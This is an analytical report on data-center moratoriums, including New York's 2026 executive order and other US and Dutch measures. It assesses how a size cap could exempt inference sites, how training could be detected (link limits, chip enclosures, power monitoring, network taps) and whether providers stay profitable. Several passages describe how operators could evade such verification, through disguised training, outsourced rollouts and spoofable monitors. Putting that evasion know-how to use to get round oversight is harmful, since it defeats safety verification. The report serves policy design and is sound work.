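On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which tells the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that the pause would last up to one year, but the law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes reviewing how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

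Projects can go ahead if the department accepted their applications as complete before July 14, or if they need only local permits. The order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

The legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would halt state permits for one year for data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, counting all facilities at the same site under common ownership or control together. It exempts projects already under construction when it takes effect. The executive order has no such exemption, according to a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

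Beyond permits, the bill would put large data centers in their own class of utility customers, so that they pay the full cost of their service. They would also have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact*). Hochul had still not signed the bill in early December, when lawmakers rallied for it (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

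The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the state's grid queue as of May 2026. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, counted 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 MW, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. They average 346 MW, and a project of that size would need seven sites to keep each below 50 MW.

The order is too recent for its effect on construction to have been measured. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives the only estimate of the investment affected, $10 billion. At the typical costs Epoch AI gives, that would pay for about 230 MW with chips included or about 710 MW without them, and either amount is at most 6 percent of the queue. If a year's delay costs $5.4 million per megawatt, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues'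 model suggests, delaying that much capacity by a year would cost between $1.2 billion and $3.9 billion.

Developers could avoid most of this loss by shrinking their projects. A site with 44 MW of IT capacity falls in the same construction price band as a much larger one. At KPMG's figure of $4.0 million a year, a full crew would cost about $91,000 per megawatt, or 1 percent of the yearly total. Over ten years that is $0.9 million per megawatt, far less than the cost of waiting a year. The hard part would be finding six more plots with grid connections.

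Shrinking a project to just under 50 MW is also risky. Foley warns that such a project could still face a 20 MW threshold if Hochul and the legislature reach a compromise. Some New York developers chose 35 MW sites for easier grid connections, and the bill would cover those sites even though the order would not.

Small projects can also meet local resistance. DataBank plans to add 15 MW to its data center in Orangetown, north of New York City, which would still leave the site under 50 MW. After months of public protest, the town's planning board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, according to Rockland County Business Journal (2026). A developer that replaced a gigawatt campus with a hundred small sites could face similar disputes in dozens of towns.

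### Other American measures

*'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 15 states introduced data center moratorium bills in 2026. Only the bills in Maine and New York passed the legislature. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that Maine's bill would have paused large projects for 18 months, but the governor vetoed it in April. Maine's pause would have been a temporary size cap, like New York's order.

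Local governments have acted more often. Dozens of municipalities in both Republican and Democratic states have passed moratoriums, and a Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July. A company that can't build in one county can usually try the next, so the cost of these pauses depends heavily on how many neighboring counties adopt them too. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Long and Webb that "the precedent" was the industry's real worry about New York.

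Most new state laws take a different approach. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, tracked 473 data center bills in the 2026 legislative sessions on behalf of an environmental justice group. By the end of July, 47 had become law or been adopted as resolutions. Sixteen imposed new regulations, and nine cut tax breaks or other incentives. Both kinds of law can raise a developer's costs without limiting the size of a site.

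The most severe proposal is the federal Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would pause data center construction nationwide. Congress could lift the pause only after passing comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. Bernard notes that state bills almost never mention concerns about AI itself, so the federal bill is much closer in purpose to a facility cap. Unlike a cap, though, it wouldn't let developers comply by building smaller data centers.

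MSCI counted more than 12 GW of data center construction starts in the United States in 2025. A pause that delayed that much AI capacity by a year would cost about $65 billion, at $5.4 million per megawatt. That estimate is probably too high, since some of those sites will hold ordinary cloud servers, which earn less per megawatt.

Representative Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat, has endorsed a federal moratorium, but it has little support in Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, told Long and Webb that a blanket pause would hand AI over to China. Most Republicans prefer a voluntary pledge in which technology companies promise to supply or pay for the power their data centers need. Gottheimer's concern that AI work would move abroad would apply equally to a strict facility cap that only one country adopted.

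### Size as a measure of harm

Opponents argue that these rules should limit the harm data centers cause rather than their size. A large campus can have efficient cooling, its own power supply and no close neighbors, while a small site can be noisy and wasteful. Splitting a 100 MW site into ten smaller ones also saves no electricity.

Dutch senators raised similar doubts in 2022. They asked why the government had chosen 10 hectares instead of 5 or 15, and why it was restricting data centers but not distribution centers, according to the record of the upper house (Eerste Kamer). The government answers in the decree's notes that other heavy users of land and power, such as refineries, mostly operate in industrial areas designed for them, and that it would assess any new project of that kind separately. The director of the Dutch data center association goes further, arguing in NVM's magazine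 (2026) that data centers are a solution to grid congestion, not its cause. In New York, the state's Business Council and a construction union objected to the bill, News From The States reports.

Supporters answer that size is a reasonable stand-in for harm. Most data centers don't strain the grid the way the largest ones do, according to a New York State Senate (2026) statement on the bill. Hochul defended the order by pointing to utility bills, water supplies and noise, according to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). The Dutch threshold has a more specific basis, since a site that needs a high-voltage connection burdens the grid differently. A threshold is also easy to check before construction, when nobody can yet measure noise or water use.

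Instead of limiting size, governments can charge developers for the harm their data centers cause. In her order, Hochul asks regulators to consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades in advance, reduce demand at peak times and contribute to an insurance pool. If such charges covered the full cost to other customers, grid costs would give governments little reason to limit size, and developers would have no reason to stop at 49 MW.

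The objection is weaker against a cap meant to slow dangerous AI training, because a site's computing power is more closely related to the harm the cap is supposed to prevent. It still applies to large sites that only serve customers, which is the main argument for exempting inference.

### From local rules to a worldwide cap

These cases may understate the cost of a worldwide cap, mainly because developers could build elsewhere. When one government refuses a project, the developer loses only the difference in value between its first- and second-choice locations. The Dutch government made its limit national partly to stop municipalities from competing for data centers. But according to the decree's notes, a very large data center in the Netherlands or a neighboring country can serve all of northwestern Europe. A company that couldn't build near Amsterdam could therefore build in Germany and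 keep its Dutch customers. Under a worldwide cap, it couldn't build at that size anywhere, and it would have to compete with every other developer for small plots.

The Dutch limit also affected few projects because most data centers were too small to reach it. A worldwide cap of 100 MW would affect about half or more of the AI capacity that Epoch AI tracks.

Complete pauses have the opposite bias. Singapore and Amsterdam stopped small projects along with large ones, and Singapore still limits the total, so a developer there can't make up for smaller sites by building more of them. A facility cap would allow that. Johor could add its 868 MW under a worldwide cap of 10 MW per facility, but its developers would have to open at least 87 sites in two years.

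## How a site could be restricted to inference

An inference exemption would let companies keep building large sites to serve customers. A regulator would have to distinguish those sites from training sites, which often use the same chips, racks and software.

### What counts as inference

The simplest test for training at a site is whether any program there changes a model's weights. Chips that serve customers run only forward passes, which turn an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights, and an optimizer step, which applies the corrections. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a forward pass on it.

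A site can pass this weights test and still do most of the work of training a model. A stricter law could add an output test, under which nobody may use the site's output to train a model above a certain size.

| Work at the site | Weights test alone | Weights and output tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning a model for a customer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
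| Writing training data for a new model | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Attempting tasks so that a model can learn from the results | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Running agents that do AI research | Allowed | Allowed |

Fine-tuning fails the weights test, but most of it takes far less computation than training a new model, and many providers sell it alongside inference. Export rules from BIS, the American agency that controls technology exports, offer one example of an exception. They don't prohibit approved data center companies from selling access to models for inference, and they permit fine-tuning of a controlled model with up to 25 percent of the operations used to train it. The copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still contains this clause.

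A limit set as a percentage of the original training compute is generous for a large model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A quarter of that is 10^24, and their draft would ban any run above that level. An absolute limit would be safer. The same draft would not restrict runs below 10^22 operations, which is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens. Few customers have that much text of their own. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody chained many small runs into a large one.

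Agents that do AI research pass both tests, because an agent designing a better training method makes the same kind of calls to a model as an agent repairing a website. Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Providers could also screen prompts and answers with a classifier, which Scher and Thiergart think would take one to two years to prepare and add less than 10 percent to the cost of inference. The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious research project needs many calls and inspectors need to catch only one. But inspectors would have to check the conversations it flagged, so they would see some customers' data.

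### How much of training looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers typically generate rollouts with vLLM or SGLang, according to *APRIL* (2025), and many providers use the same programs to serve customers.

*SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take up 70 percent of the computing in reinforcement learning when answers run to 16,000 tokens. *DARTS* (2026) also finds that rollouts are the main bottleneck. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the share varies with the model, the task and answer length.

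Inference can make up close to 100 percent of the computation in training. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas to a large one whose weights never change. Before the small model's first update, scoring its suggestions for each problem takes 1,024 answers from the large model and 1,024 calls to a judge.

These figures cover only reinforcement learning, and developers rarely publish what share of their training compute goes to it. If reinforcement learning used half of that compute and rollouts used 70 percent of that half, rollouts would make up 35 percent of all training compute.

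A developer can send this work to other sites. If s is the share of a run that other sites can do, a capped training site can support a run of this size:

largest run = cap / (1 − s)

With a 100 MW cap and s at 0.7, the developer could use 100 MW to update the weights and 233 MW elsewhere for rollouts. At 0.9, the run could use 1 GW in total. An exemption makes this cheaper, but the developer doesn't need one. Rollouts are independent of each other, so in the 0.7 case three ordinary 78 MW sites could produce them instead. To prevent this, the output test would have to apply to sites of every size.

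Inspectors could enforce that test more easily by looking for frequent deliveries of new weights, a sign that a site is generating rollouts for training. Rollouts normally have to come from the latest version of the model, and in SortedRL, one round for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 20 minutes. At two bytes per weight, each rollout site would receive 64 GB every round, whereas a site that serves customers might go weeks without a new model. Inspectors would not have this clue when the large model stays fixed, as in Beyond Repeated Sampling and most work that generates training data. They would then have to find out where the output goes.

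### Limits on links between pods

A pod is a group of chips with very fast links to each other and slower links to everything outside. A link limit makes the outside links slower still. The pod can still send text to customers, but it can't exchange training updates with other pods fast enough for them to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit a second for each 128-chip pod, with a physical switch on the network equipment that inspectors and cameras can check.

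Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small prototype from two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB a second. They propose a limit of 1 MB a second. Image generation came closest to that limit, with a peak of 700 KB a second at one request every two seconds. A rack that made ten times as many images would need about 7 MB a second, so providers of image services would need a higher limit.

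They also tested DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains separately and combines its results with the others only every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but traffic still came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which were easy to distinguish from inference.

The monitoring software takes a couple of person-weeks to install and needs no new hardware. But it runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version trivially spoofable. A trustworthy version would need special network equipment, cameras and physical inspections, which Scher and Thiergart thought was feasible in under two years. Inspectors would learn how much data crosses each link but could not read it.

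Loading a model is the most obvious inconvenience. At 1 megabit a second, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to transfer. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the fast links occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A provider could keep a copy of each model on storage inside the pod so that a crash wouldn't leave the chips idle until the next opening.

Link limits don't prevent training inside a pod. A rack of 72 GB300 chips running at 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed would take about 160 days to perform 10^24 operations and 440 years to perform 10^27. Link limits therefore work well against the largest training runs but poorly against small ones.

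### The gap between text and training traffic

Take a rack of 72 chips that runs DeepSeek-R1. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens a second and that each token takes two bytes to send:

text traffic = 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB a second

If the rack were one of many training the same model, it would send a two-byte correction for each of the model's 671 billion parameters and receive the combined corrections back. With one exchange every ten seconds:

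training traffic = 2 × 671 billion × 2 bytes / 10 seconds = 268 GB a second

The gap is about 186,000-fold, but better training methods can narrow it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce training traffic to 27 MB a second.

Moving conversations between pods also narrows the gap, because it increases the traffic that inference needs. At 35,136 bytes per token, a DeepSeek conversation's KV cache is about 17,600 times as big as its text. If the rack only processed prompts and passed every finished cache to another pod to write the answers, it would send out 25 GB a second.

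| Traffic across the rack's boundary | Data per second | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.44 MB | 1 |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 27 MB | 19 |
| Every conversation's cache | 25 GB | 17,600 |
| Ordinary training | 268 GB | 186,000 |

A link that could carry all those KV caches would have over 900 times the capacity that low-communication training needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left KV caching out of their tests, so their limit does not account for it.

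A provider can avoid most of this traffic by processing the prompt and writing the answer in the same pod, as the DeepSeek V4 Pro setups described earlier did within one rack. If a conversation has to move, the provider can send the text and let the new pod rebuild the cache. For a 136,000-token conversation, the text takes about a quarter of a second to cross a 1 MB per second link, while the cache would take 80 minutes.

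Rebuilding caches uses chip time, though. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and chips could in theory reuse about 96 percent of them, leaving roughly 3,500 new tokens to process. Moving the session to a new pod would mean processing the other 84,000 again. If just 1 percent of requests landed on a new pod, prompt processing would rise by about 24 percent. Providers would therefore need to leave room for sessions to grow in each pod as well as at each site.

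Even for text, the limit must be set carefully. A rack running at full speed would need slightly more than 1 MB a second. If the regulator raised the limit to 2 MB a second, low-communication training would run only 13 times slower than on unrestricted links. Compressing the text would allow a lower limit. Scher and Thiergart think a token could take less than one bit, and at one bit the rack would need only 90 kilobytes a second. A limit of 200 kilobytes a second would then slow training about 130-fold.

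### Fixed sets and approved programs

With a fixed set of chips, the hardware enforces the pod's boundary. Each chip uses encryption to check the identity of any chip that tries to connect and refuses those outside the set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes encrypted links that could limit how many chips join together. Inspectors could confirm which chips are connected without seeing what they compute.

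Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips with security this strong would take two to five years to design and install in large enough numbers. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, privacy and the effect on daily operations among the unsolved problems. Encryption could also slow the links inside the pod, which matter most at the speeds chat services use.

A fixed set is less flexible than a link limit. A provider that bought sets of 72 chips couldn't combine them later to run a model that needed five racks. A regulator might still prefer fixed sets, because a government that left an agreement could undo a link limit just by changing the network equipment.

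An approved list controls which programs a chip may run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could refuse work that broke the rules, such as a large computation without a current license. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could disable the chip permanently. The design can also guarantee that certain workloads will always be allowed, which would protect customers if a regulator changed its mind.

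Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could add such enclosures to existing chips within one to three years. Petrie and colleagues warn that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Encryption would protect customers' data and the model's weights, but the operator would have to register each model.

The main operating cost would come from waiting for approval of new serving software. Providers change this software constantly, and improvements recently cut the cost of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 56 percent within weeks. If approval had taken a month, a provider would have paid more than twice as much per token as necessary during that month. A regulator could approve only the models, but it would then need another way to make sure the serving software did no training.

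### Monitoring declared work

Under this method, the operator declares what its chips are doing and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements. Electricity use is a useful measurement because the optimizer step in training leaves a recognizable pattern. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, using a probe on the chip's power supply. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2 percent with nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Their method doesn't slow the chips or expose weights or data, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. It also needs hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings.

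Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared a chip's current with earlier recordings of permitted work and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. The result depends on clean recordings and comes from a single chip running a small model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce about 570 an hour across the 5,000 chips in a 10 MW site. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, since a large training run synchronizes its chips.

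Metering power for the whole building would avoid thousands of separate alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a simple meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise hid training for minutes at a time, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it within a day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with the disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute.

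All these methods look for training, so they would correctly label rollouts and data generation as inference. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a regulator needs to know much more than how compute is split between training and inference. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that could identify every forward pass. Network taps copy the traffic and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each message, while the operator keeps the originals. Inspectors later pick random samples. A sealed computer on the site reruns them to check that the declared model produced the recorded answers, and shows the inspectors only the result.

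The text from a 10 MW site would come to about 9 terabytes a day, which is cheap to store. Keeping it could be a bigger problem for providers that promise to delete customers' prompts immediately.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the site's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, or under $4,400 per megawatt, and that taps on internal links would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent. With Epoch AI's recovery factor for servers and networks, the internal taps would cost $21,000 to $158,000 per megawatt a year. Parts for the taps already exist, but nobody has yet proved that the whole system works, and copper cables inside racks are much harder to tap than fiber. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify data center work within a few years if they made a serious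 effort. One approach would require special monitoring hardware and a shared data center that both sides had checked.

### Chips built only for inference

Some companies already sell or plan chips designed for inference. D-Matrix's Raptor stacks the processor on top of the memory, which makes reading weights faster and saves energy. HotHardware, a technology news site, notes that the chip isn't suited to training enormous models. A regulator could check a site full of such chips by counting them, without looking at any customer's data.

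A developer with enough chips that are inefficient at training might still use them to train, so the law would have to require chips that physically couldn't train. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the measures that need an early start. Owners couldn't move these chips between training and serving, and the chips would be harder to resell. The chips might make up for these losses if they produced tokens more cheaply.

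No method catches every hard case:

| Method | Run across many pods | Fine-tuning inside one pod | Rollouts from a changing model | Training data from an approved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link limits or fixed sets | Slows it greatly | No | Slows delivery of new weights | No |
| Approved programs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each version needs approval | No |
| Power and chip readings | Usually | Usually | No | No |
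| Taps with reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by tracing the output |
| Inference-only chips | Yes, if they can't train | Yes, if they can't train | No | No |

Combining approved programs with taps would cover the most but be the hardest to build. Link limits with a power meter could start sooner and would be enough for a law that aimed only to stop the largest training runs.

### Three forms of exemption

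A full exemption would let an inference site grow to any size, which would preserve nearly all the savings of large campuses. Enforcement would depend entirely on checks that the site runs only inference, because an operator who cheated could use a gigawatt campus for training.

A law could let inference sites be bigger than other sites but still limit their size, for example by capping them at 100 MW and other sites at 10 MW. Most of the extra construction, staff and cooling costs of a 10 MW cap disappear by 100 MW, so providers would gain little from a cap above 100 MW except having fewer plots and grid connections to find.

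Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, sites could be any size, but inspectors would monitor them all. Companies could keep running existing models. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Better security hardware could later reduce the number of inspections and allow a wider range of uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information.

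Monitoring can cost as much as the cap it replaces. Cankaya wants verification to add less than 10 percent to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. If chips, servers and networks cost $30 million per megawatt, those limits come to $720,000 and $72,000 per megawatt a year. A 10 MW cap adds between $290,000 and $720,000 in construction, staff, cooling and fiber. A provider could save most of that if monitoring cost 1 percent, but nothing if it cost 10 percent. A 100 MW cap adds less than $60,000, so a provider would want an exemption mainly to avoid searching for more sites.

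Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human would limit inference as well. It sets a speed limit of 10^20 operations per second and suggests hardware that allows inference in small increments and stops when a regulator withholds the next permit. The speed limit equals about 550 full racks working on a single system. Serving ordinary customers requires far less, since one or two racks can hold a complete model.

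### The safety argument against an exemption

People who want a cap for safety reasons may object that inference can be dangerous too. At NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, a gigawatt campus with 500,000 chips could run about 29 million agents at once. Scher and colleagues worry that AI systems doing AI research could produce far more capable ones within months or a few years. If that happened, an exemption for inference would leave the activity that most needed control outside the cap.

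But a facility cap wouldn't prevent it. A hundred 10 MW sites could run the same 29 million agents, and because agents work well on separate racks, splitting them across sites would hardly slow them down. A government that feared this would need to limit total compute, the speed of each system, or the kinds of work agents may do.

A stronger objection is that an owner could convert a large inference site to training. The table shows how long a training run of 10^27 operations would take on GB300 chips, assuming they run at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed and all the fast links are already in place.

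| Size of the inference site | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6.3 years |
| 100 MW | 7.6 months |
| 1 GW | 23 days |

A training run at a one-gigawatt site could finish before a government had agreed on what its inspectors had found. The same run would take longer at a small site, giving the government more time, provided the developer can't link several sites together.

A regulator could use the same calculation to set a higher cap for inference. If the regulator needed 90 days to detect a violation and shut the site down, the cap would be about 260 MW with today's chips. The cap would have to halve roughly every two years as chips improved, or sooner if developers learned to train good models with less computing.

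Hardware restrictions could justify allowing a larger site by making conversion to training slower. If the links between pods were limited, the developer would first have to replace or reconnect the network between thousands of pods while inspectors watched. If the chips couldn't train, it would have to buy and install new ones, which would cost about $30 billion for a gigawatt.

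## Whether providers would stay profitable under an inference exemption

An inference exemption helps a provider only if it can make money from inference alone. Accounts for 2026 show large profits at the biggest cloud companies and losses at CoreWeave, a leading neocloud, although all of them have more customers than they can serve.

### Sales, spending and contracts in 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, earned $17.8 billion in operating income on sales of $46.0 billion between July and September (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). That is a margin of 39 percent. Azure, Microsoft's competing service, took in $33.2 billion (杨, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*, 2026). Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The spending figures below come from Fitzgerald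 (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from Chittum.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 39% | 48% (Azure) | Over 100% |
| Capital spending, July to September | $78.7 billion | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Capital spending expected for 2026 | $220 billion | $170 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |

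Customers have signed contracts for much more. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Microsoft's backlog is $677 billion across all its commercial products, including office software, according to its *FY27 Q1* press release. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that contracted revenue had grown 84 percent in a year, but only 25 percent without OpenAI. Those rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion, or about a third of Microsoft's total.

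Capital spending now exceeds the cash some of these companies earn. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. A cap would therefore take effect when hyperscalers had large profits but little spare cash.

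CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent to $3.66 billion in the third quarter, but its operating income of $207 million covered only about a quarter of its $846 million interest bill, according to Dina (2026) in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. It owed about $46.9 billion. Some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16 percent, according to Wheatley (2026) in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. CoreWeave expects to raise most of its capital for 2027 from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

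AI developers disclose less about the profit they make on inference. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, and that a tenfold improvement in efficiency over the next year would let it become profitable once sales are large enough. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing.

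### How much of the business is inference

These accounts don't separate inference from training, but Microsoft's can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on large-scale training by outside developers. Nearly 90 percent of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies, which leaves a little over $21 billion from the model companies. If they spent all of that on Azure, they accounted for about a fifth of Azure's revenue, and some of that spending paid for inference for their own customers. Large-scale training by outside developers is therefore probably less than a fifth of Azure's business. This estimate excludes Microsoft's own training and the smaller-scale training that ordinary companies do.

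Training's share is much higher at the biggest AI sites, many of which companies are building mainly for that purpose. An inference exemption would therefore cover most of what a broad cloud company sells, but perhaps less than half of the planned use of a new gigawatt campus.

### A test of viability

An inference site is commercially viable if its revenue covers its running costs and the cost of its capital over the life of the chips. For one megawatt over one year:

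price per chip-hour × chips × hours sold ≥ running costs + yearly capital cost + overhead

Whether a provider looks profitable depends on the measure used. CoreWeave (2026) reported second-quarter adjusted earnings of $1.51 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, or 59 percent of revenue. Depreciation, mostly the wear and aging of equipment, was $1.39 billion and interest was $640 million, which together exceeded those earnings. A company that ignored both costs could look profitable until it had to replace its chips.

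In Epoch AI's cost model, capital, electricity and upkeep cost $8.5 million per megawatt per year. CoreWeave spent another $238 million in the quarter on sales, marketing and administration. Its active power grew by nearly 500 MW to 1.5 GW during those three months, averaging about 1.25 GW, so this overhead was about $0.8 million per megawatt per year. Together, these costs bring the right-hand side to about $9.3 million per megawatt per year.

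Estimates of revenue per megawatt differ by a factor of almost three. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a full 100 MW site would bring in nearly $200 million a month at current prices and rates of use, or about $24 million per megawatt a year. At 500 chips per megawatt, each chip would have to earn about $5.50 every hour of the year. CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue works out to $8.2 million per megawatt a year, and its third-quarter revenue to at most $9.8 million, assuming it had no less power than in June.

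Part of the gap arises because CoreWeave counts new power as active before all of it earns money. The rest is probably due to contracts, since large customers pay less per hour when they commit for several years, and CoreWeave signed some of its contracts when chips were easier to get. Hourly prices for older chips suggest a figure in between. At the $2.60 an hour that Yuan and Long give for an H100, a megawatt would earn about $16 million a year if customers rented the chips all year and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

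An inference site earns more than twice what it costs under the highest estimate, but at CoreWeave's average it roughly breaks even or loses money before any new rule applies.

### The cost of keeping chips for inference

Demand for inference rises and falls over the day, and a company that also develops models can use the quiet hours for training. It would lose that option at an exempt site. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, describes Azure's infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning the company can move it between customers and models as demand changes.

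A site large enough for DeepSeek's peak demand, which is 23 percent above its average, leaves 19 percent of its chip-hours unused. A provider that balances requests worldwide would waste less. Xia and colleagues found that peak demand across five regions was 1.3 times the daily low. If average demand were halfway between the two, about 12 percent of chip-hours would be unused.

The loss depends on what else the chips are allowed to do in those hours. With no other work, it could reach 19 percent of the site's yearly cost. The chips could also process jobs that customers don't need right away, such as summarizing an archive overnight. If that work filled every idle hour but paid half the normal rate, the loss would be 6 to 9 percent. A law that tested only whether weights change would also allow rollouts, and a developer with plenty of rollouts to run might lose almost nothing.

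| Use of the quiet hours | Loss per MW per year |
|---|---|
| Rollouts for the company's own models | Close to zero |
| Batch jobs at half price | $0.5 million to $0.8 million |
| None | $1.0 million to $1.6 million |

These figures value an idle hour at its average cost, which slightly overstates the loss because idle chips use less electricity. They don't apply to an inference provider that never trains models, unless it would have rented out its spare hours for training.

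Developers also use chips for training while they are new and move them to serving later. A regulator has little reason to forbid this, since the move reduces the computing available for training. A badly drafted rule could still block it, for instance by tying each sealed chip permanently to one purpose. If training chips then had a working life of three years, their yearly cost would be about $13 million per megawatt in Epoch AI's model, $4.5 million more than the standard estimate. An exemption must prevent the opposite move, from serving back to training. Giving up that option costs developers less, because they prefer their newest chips for training.

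It is harder to estimate what providers would lose in the growing market for services that combine training and inference. In the second quarter, CoreWeave launched tools that connect training, inference and reinforcement learning so that customers' agents can keep improving in use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urges companies to train their own models on the records their agents produce. A site barred from changing model weights couldn't sell the training part of such a service, but a provider could do that part at a smaller site nearby.

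### Which assumption breaks the example

Take an inference site that starts out earning $24 million per megawatt. Google gives its servers a useful life of six years, and prices will probably fall over that time as newer chips arrive. If each year's revenue is r times the year before, the average over six years is:

average revenue = $24 million × (1 − r^6) / (6 × (1 − r))

The site remains viable as long as this average exceeds its yearly cost. The table adds the rules one at a time and shows how fast revenue could fall before the site failed. It uses two monitoring costs, $72,000 and $720,000 per megawatt a year, which are the 1 percent and 10 percent levels from Cankaya's target.

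| Rule | Yearly cost per MW | Fastest yearly fall in revenue the site survives |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a 100 MW cap | $9.3 million | 41% |
| 10 MW cap, highest estimate | $10.0 million | 38% |
| Exemption, cheap monitoring, batch jobs at half price | $10.1 million | 37% |
| Exemption, expensive monitoring, idle chips unused | $11.6 million | 31% |

None of the rules alone would make the example site unprofitable, but a lower price would. If the site earned CoreWeave's $8.2 million per megawatt, it would be unprofitable in every row of the table, including the one with no rule. Borrowing costs also matter more than the cap. CoreWeave is negotiating a loan tied to customer contracts at 7 to 7.5 percent, about half what its junk bonds yield. On $30 million of chips, the difference in interest is roughly $2.2 million in the first year, three times the highest estimate of what a 10 MW cap would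 cost.

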